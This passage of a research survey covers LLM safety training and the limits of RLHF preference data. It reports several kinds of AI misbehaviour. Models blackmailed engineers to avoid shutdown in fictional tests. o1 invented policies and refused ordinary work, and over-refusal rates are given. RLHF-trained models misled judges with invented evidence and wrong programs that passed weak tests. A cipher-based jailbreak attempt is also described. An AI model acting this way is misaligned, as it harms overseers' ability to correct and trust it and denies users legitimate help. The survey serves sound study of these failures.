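4. It ran RL with a reward model that could read the policy.

In one example, a user encodes a question about avoiding the police in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The o1 model decodes the question in its reasoning, compares it with the policy and refuses.

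In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reports error rates for o1 and GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers, difficult prompts | 28.7% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe answers, toxic WildChat conversations | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Over-refusal, standard prompts | 9% | 7% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Unsafe answers, prompts with images | 1% | 4% |
| Over-refusal, prompts with images | 52% | 4% |

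On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o. With images, it refused far fewer harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe answers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because the two models also differ in general reasoning ability.

A model that reasons about policies can also make one up. OpenAI ran an automated monitor for deception on about 102,000 answers and found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application because it decided that doing so would be cheating. Some unsafe behavior also survives this kind of training, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces part of it to the base model.

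Results with small open models are worse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-training methods, SafePATH and STAR-1, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and 36.4% with STAR-1. When the model had to piece together a harmful goal from fragments of a long text, 18% of its answers were still unsafe with SafePATH and 45% with STAR-1. STAR-1 trains a model to reason about safety rules in much the same way as deliberative alignment. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a STAR-1 model refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". These methods used different models and data from OpenAI's, so the results show that the approach can fail badly but don't show that it did in o1.

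### Safe completions

Even a model that knows the policy may have to guess what a user intends. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused a blunter request for the same details, so someone with bad intentions could get them by rewording the request.

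Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, rewards the model according to what its answer contains. The policy prohibits answers that would make harm materially easier, so the model can give general information about a risky subject but not instructions. If a user states an intention to do harm, the model should still refuse.

The training starts with a version of deliberative alignment that teaches three kinds of response: a full answer, a safe general answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the RL stage, the reward is

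$$r=h\cdot s$$

where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. An answer can be helpful without doing what the user asked, for example by explaining a risk or suggesting a lawful alternative.

With the product, a high score on one measure can still partly make up for a lower score on the other. An answer with a minor violation, at h = 1 and s = 0.7, would earn 0.7 and beat the safe overview. Both scores also depend on one prompt and one final answer, so they can't reflect harm from combining several harmless-looking answers.

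To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with safe completions gave fewer unsafe answers to ambiguous requests and about as many to harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers also scored higher for helpfulness, slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale on malicious ones. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives scores up to 3, so the large gain on malicious requests partly reflects what the training rewarded.

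People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the models, on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answer judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

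The main results include helpfulness scores but no over-refusal rate. A needless refusal lowers the helpfulness score, so the small gain on harmless requests suggests that over-refusal did not get worse.

The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that others have also been moving from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives.

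### Whether safety training carries over to new situations

All of these tests measure how models answer requests, but a model that works as an agent also has to choose its own actions, often in situations its safety training did not cover. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in fictional scenarios, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think Claude 4 did this mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools.

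To find out what would close the gap, they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets. They then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in test scenarios:

| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model also explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
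| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior helped much more when they included the reasons for it. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model in those conversations only advises a user and takes no action itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

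The advice data also gave the best overall result on a broader automated alignment assessment. Training on scenarios like those in the blackmail test generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of general good behavior because the model had trained on similar scenarios.

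Other kinds of indirect training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later RL. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also reduced misaligned actions, even though the model didn't need the tools.

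These results support the approach of *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. It replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. But the experiments used older models and artificial scenarios, and the figures measure misaligned actions, not needless refusals.

Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on situations like those in the test makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it elsewhere.

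The tests of safe completions have a different limitation, because Yuan and colleagues graded only answers to prompts. A model could score well on them and still deceive users or go beyond its authorized tasks when working as an agent. The gains in safety and helpfulness since 2022 are well supported for chat requests, but much less for agents acting on their own.

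## Judging what comparisons leave out

A safety policy or rubric states some of a developer's intentions, but a preference pair contains only two answers and a label. Critics argue that such labels can't fully convey people's intentions, however many a developer collects. A label records which answer a judge favored at the time, but not why. Judges often see only part of what matters, and they disagree. The right answer can also depend on who is asking and for what purpose. A model could therefore fit the labels perfectly and still not do what people want.

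Each of these premises is true to some extent. The dispute is over how much harm results in practice and whether better data collection can prevent it.

### A choice without its reasons

Suppose a judge picks an answer that is both more accurate and more neatly formatted than the other. The label doesn't record which quality decided the choice. A reward model can separate the two only if the data include enough pairs in which the more accurate answer is the less neatly formatted one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this problem as a limitation of RLHF, which often learns what correlates with people's feedback instead of what caused it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so all of the answers, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

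Asking judges for their reasons may add less to comparisons than one would expect. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, analyzes NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, which has scores and written comments as well as preferences. Binary choices carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' pooled preference, and scores and comments added only a little. The comments were more useful for explaining why annotators disagreed.

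This is a fair reply if the goal is to predict what judges will choose. But that analysis used a preference as its target, which favors binary labels. The reasons behind a preference matter more when the answers change. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward neatness instead of accuracy works well until the policy starts writing neat answers that are wrong.

### Judges who see only part of the matter

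*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it from flat images, so it learned to move between them and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. In another study the paper cites, people missed over half of the critical errors in summaries even with no time limit.

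Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to exploit such gaps. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with PPO in two separate runs, one using a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments and the other using a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In a programming task, a model of the same size earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because programmers in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

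The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes per answer, which was too short to read the whole passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
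| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how convincing the errors were, separate from any change in accuracy. After RLHF, the reading model backed wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Some wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote, and the code was harder to read.

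The reading results are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The policy received so little of it during training that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't detect correct answers, so the policy could earn more reward only by sounding convincing. Wen's group replied that they limited the information by design, since real judges can't check long documents either, but their paper doesn't mention this.

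Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages instead of truncated ones, a newer Llama model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the truncation, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which the truncation was milder and affected about a third of the prompts.

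The original experiment therefore shows what RLHF can do when the scorer has no access to the facts, but not how often this happens in a well-built pipeline. The repair also supports the best reply to this premise, which is to give judges and reward models the information they need. Casper and colleagues expect this to fail on tasks so hard that people judge them badly even with all the relevant information.

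### People who disagree

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated up to four models' answers to each opening message. They chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to hold some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects.

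In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of each at 86–89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether it should reflect their values, with ratings that averaged 54 and varied widely.

Participants' rankings of the models varied by region and topic. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. In a US sample matched to the census, people choosing between the most popular model and three others would have picked the most popular one at most 45% of the time.

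Some of this variation has little to do with culture. Rankings based on 100 people were noisy, most regions were represented by only a few countries, and people in different places asked about different things. A 45% share for the top choice among four models is well above the 25% expected by chance. But ratings differed even between people who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists. The dataset may understate the differences, since every participant was an English-speaking online worker.

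### Answers that depend on who asks

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gets slightly more relevant answers, but some low-income students don't learn how they could afford college.

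In this example, the user's income is hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. A judge's identity, values, instructions and momentary mistakes are also hidden context if the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. The concept therefore covers much of what the critics have in mind, and it lets us describe precisely what standard training does with the missing information.

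### How pooled comparisons become a vote

Suppose 60% of users gain 1 from getting answer A instead of answer B, while 40% lose 5. The average effect of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its Bradley–Terry score is about 0.41 above B's. If the 40% lost only 1, the average effect would be +0.2, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

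Optimization can then exaggerate the majority preference. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the ideal policy at β = 1 writes A 60% of the time, matching A's share of the vote. At β = 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time.

A single judge can cause the same problem. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of answer is always worth 1 and another is worth 10, but the judge overlooks the second kind's value 60% of the time. Even by the judge's own ratings, the second kind averages 4 and the first averages 1, yet the second loses most comparisons.

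Siththaranjan and colleagues also show what the reward model learns in place of average benefit. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons that answer a wins against answer b, averaged over the hidden context. Assume unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

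$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\left(r(a)-r(b)\right)=\sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b)$$

The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so ranking answers by score also ranks them by average win rate. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

The Borda count can hide disagreement completely. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Every answer wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score and the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, just as it would if nobody cared which answer they got.

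It can also pass over an answer that beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Suppose three of five judges rank A > B > C and the other two rank B > C > A. A beats each rival three to two, which gives it 6 wins in 10 comparisons. B gets 2 wins against A and 5 against C, so it has the highest score with 7. A's three supporters could change this by pretending to like B least. B would then have 4 wins and C would have 5, so A would have the highest score with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

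In that example, the group's order of A and B flips although no judge changed their own order of the two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule has some such flaw. With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
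- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person always decides the result.

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, cites the theorem as one of the points where the theory behind RLHF breaks down. It does rule out a perfect way to pool rankings, but it has several limits:

- It doesn't make all rules equally bad.
- It covers only rules that work from rankings, so a developer who could measure how much each person gains or loses would escape it. The difficulty there is that nobody has an agreed way to compare one person's 5 with another's.
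- It requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting is consistent when people's tastes fall along a single line, for example from short answers to long ones, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal.
- It concerns one ranking for the whole group, which isn't needed if each user can get a different answer.

The comparison with voting is also inexact. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an argument that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast range of possible answers and changes as the data come in. Pooling can work well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise on every answer. The Pell Grant case is different because the people who disagree with the majority have much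 more at stake.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Casper and colleagues sort RLHF's problems by whether better practice could fix them. They consider unrepresentative labelers and careless mistakes tractable. They consider other limits fundamental: people can be misled, people can't judge very hard tasks well, and a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. Overcoming these would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They admit that the distinction isn't sharp, and they recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards instead of abandoning it.

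The argument about a single reward function is strongest when the function receives only a prompt and an answer. If it also receives facts about the user, it can score the same answer differently for different people. This helps with recorded differences between users, but not with conflicts over how a model should treat third parties.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences are the right target for alignment. A labeler who marks one answer as more helpful is usually applying a standard for assistants, and may not personally want either answer. In their view, RLHF already aligns models with such standards, which developers mislabel as preferences. They propose aligning each system with norms that suit its role and that should be negotiated by the people affected. They argue that a good assistant leaves hard choices to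 the user, respects the user's values as well as the immediate request, and may refuse to harm others.

They accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving math homework, where people readily trade one quality against another. They also doubt that every judgment should count equally. People most exposed to a harm might get more say in what counts as harmful, and copyright holders might get a veto over copying even if most users would enjoy the result.

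People also disagree about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that society will have to decide what makes a good assistant, which still requires combining people's views. Views about norms may be easier to combine, though. Two people who disagree about abortion might still agree that an assistant should explain both positions.

Lambert's position is more practical. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, which summarizes a chapter from Lambert's textbook, says that RLHF will never be fully solved but remains useful because it operates on "more tractable problems of style and performance". Lambert writes that developers aim to maximize performance on specific skills and don't measure how well a model matches specific values.

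The PRISM survey partly supports Lambert. Where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as accurate and fluent text, pooling their choices should lose little. But a reward model for general chat also affects how firmly a policy corrects a user, when it refuses, and which side of a dispute it presents as reasonable. These are questions of value, even if the developer only meant to improve style. Casper and colleagues may therefore be right about what RLHF can't do, even if Lambert is right about what developers mostly use it for.

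### Adding the missing context

The most direct remedy is to state the context in the prompt and collect labels from judges who see the same information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest letting users select a mode, or having a system prompt describe the situation, and weighting the qualities of an answer accordingly. This would fix the admissions chatbot if students stated their income, but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant has no reason to mention it. Context can also do harm. In Meta's tests, a matching user profile made the models more sycophantic.

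Developers can still look for signs of context that nobody recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, each with a probability. A wide range suggests that judges applied different standards.

They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training:

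| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| All labels, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| All labels, range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| All labels, range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging an answer by the low end of its range nearly halved the failures of the ordinary reward model and slightly reduced accuracy. These figures cover only the reward models' choices, because the researchers didn't train a chatbot against those models. The cautious rule also marks down answers that judges disagree about, which could include information that only a minority needs.

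Personal reward models go further and learn what each user wants. For private matters such as tone or length, this removes the need to combine people's preferences. The main obstacle is data, since even PRISM has only about five conversations per person. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes a less demanding approach that trains one model to take the desired balance of qualities as an input, so that a user can adjust the balance without retraining.

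Personalization doesn't settle whether a model should give people what they ask for. Kirk and colleagues note that some participants wanted humanlike models despite evidence of harm, and some wanted models to take their side in political arguments. If an answer affects other people, the user's preferences can't be the only consideration.

Public input addresses those shared questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention collective constitutional AI, a version of Anthropic's method that draws its principles from the public, and moral graphs, another way of gathering people's views on what a model should do. The results depend on whom the developer asks. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups from their US sample choose one model for everyone. Small groups were more likely to choose badly, and all-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Compared with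 representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white participants chose models that had higher average ratings across the population but left non-white participants worse off.

### Who writes the criteria

Rubrics and written principles can include what comparisons leave out. An author who knows that answer A means a loss of 5 for some users can penalize that harm heavily, even if most users would vote for A. A criterion such as "mentions need-based aid" would protect low-income students even if few of them use the chatbot. Anthropic's constitution also includes reasons, which a preference label can't convey.

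A rubric can only account for problems its writer knows about, while comparisons can capture qualities that people notice but can't describe. Developers also often have a language model write the rubric, so the criteria depend on what that model learned in training. Learning the criteria from preference data, as Rubric-ARM does, brings back the hidden context in the labels.

Automatic checks have a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues' programming reward came from tests rather than a learned reward model, but models trained on it still wrote incorrect programs that fooled the judges, because it ran only the two easiest tests. When they trained models on full correctness instead, accuracy improved and the errors misled people far less often. A thorough check can therefore make up for what hurried judges miss. Someone still has to choose the tests, though, and passing them all doesn't show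 that the program was worth writing.

Rubrics and checks therefore shift much of the problem to the people who write them. This is an improvement for contested questions, because outsiders can read a published criterion, object to it and propose another. The benefit depends on whether the trained model follows the text. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, but Lambert notes that the link from training data to behavior remains "largely unaudited", since outsiders can't see the data or the instructions that labelers received.
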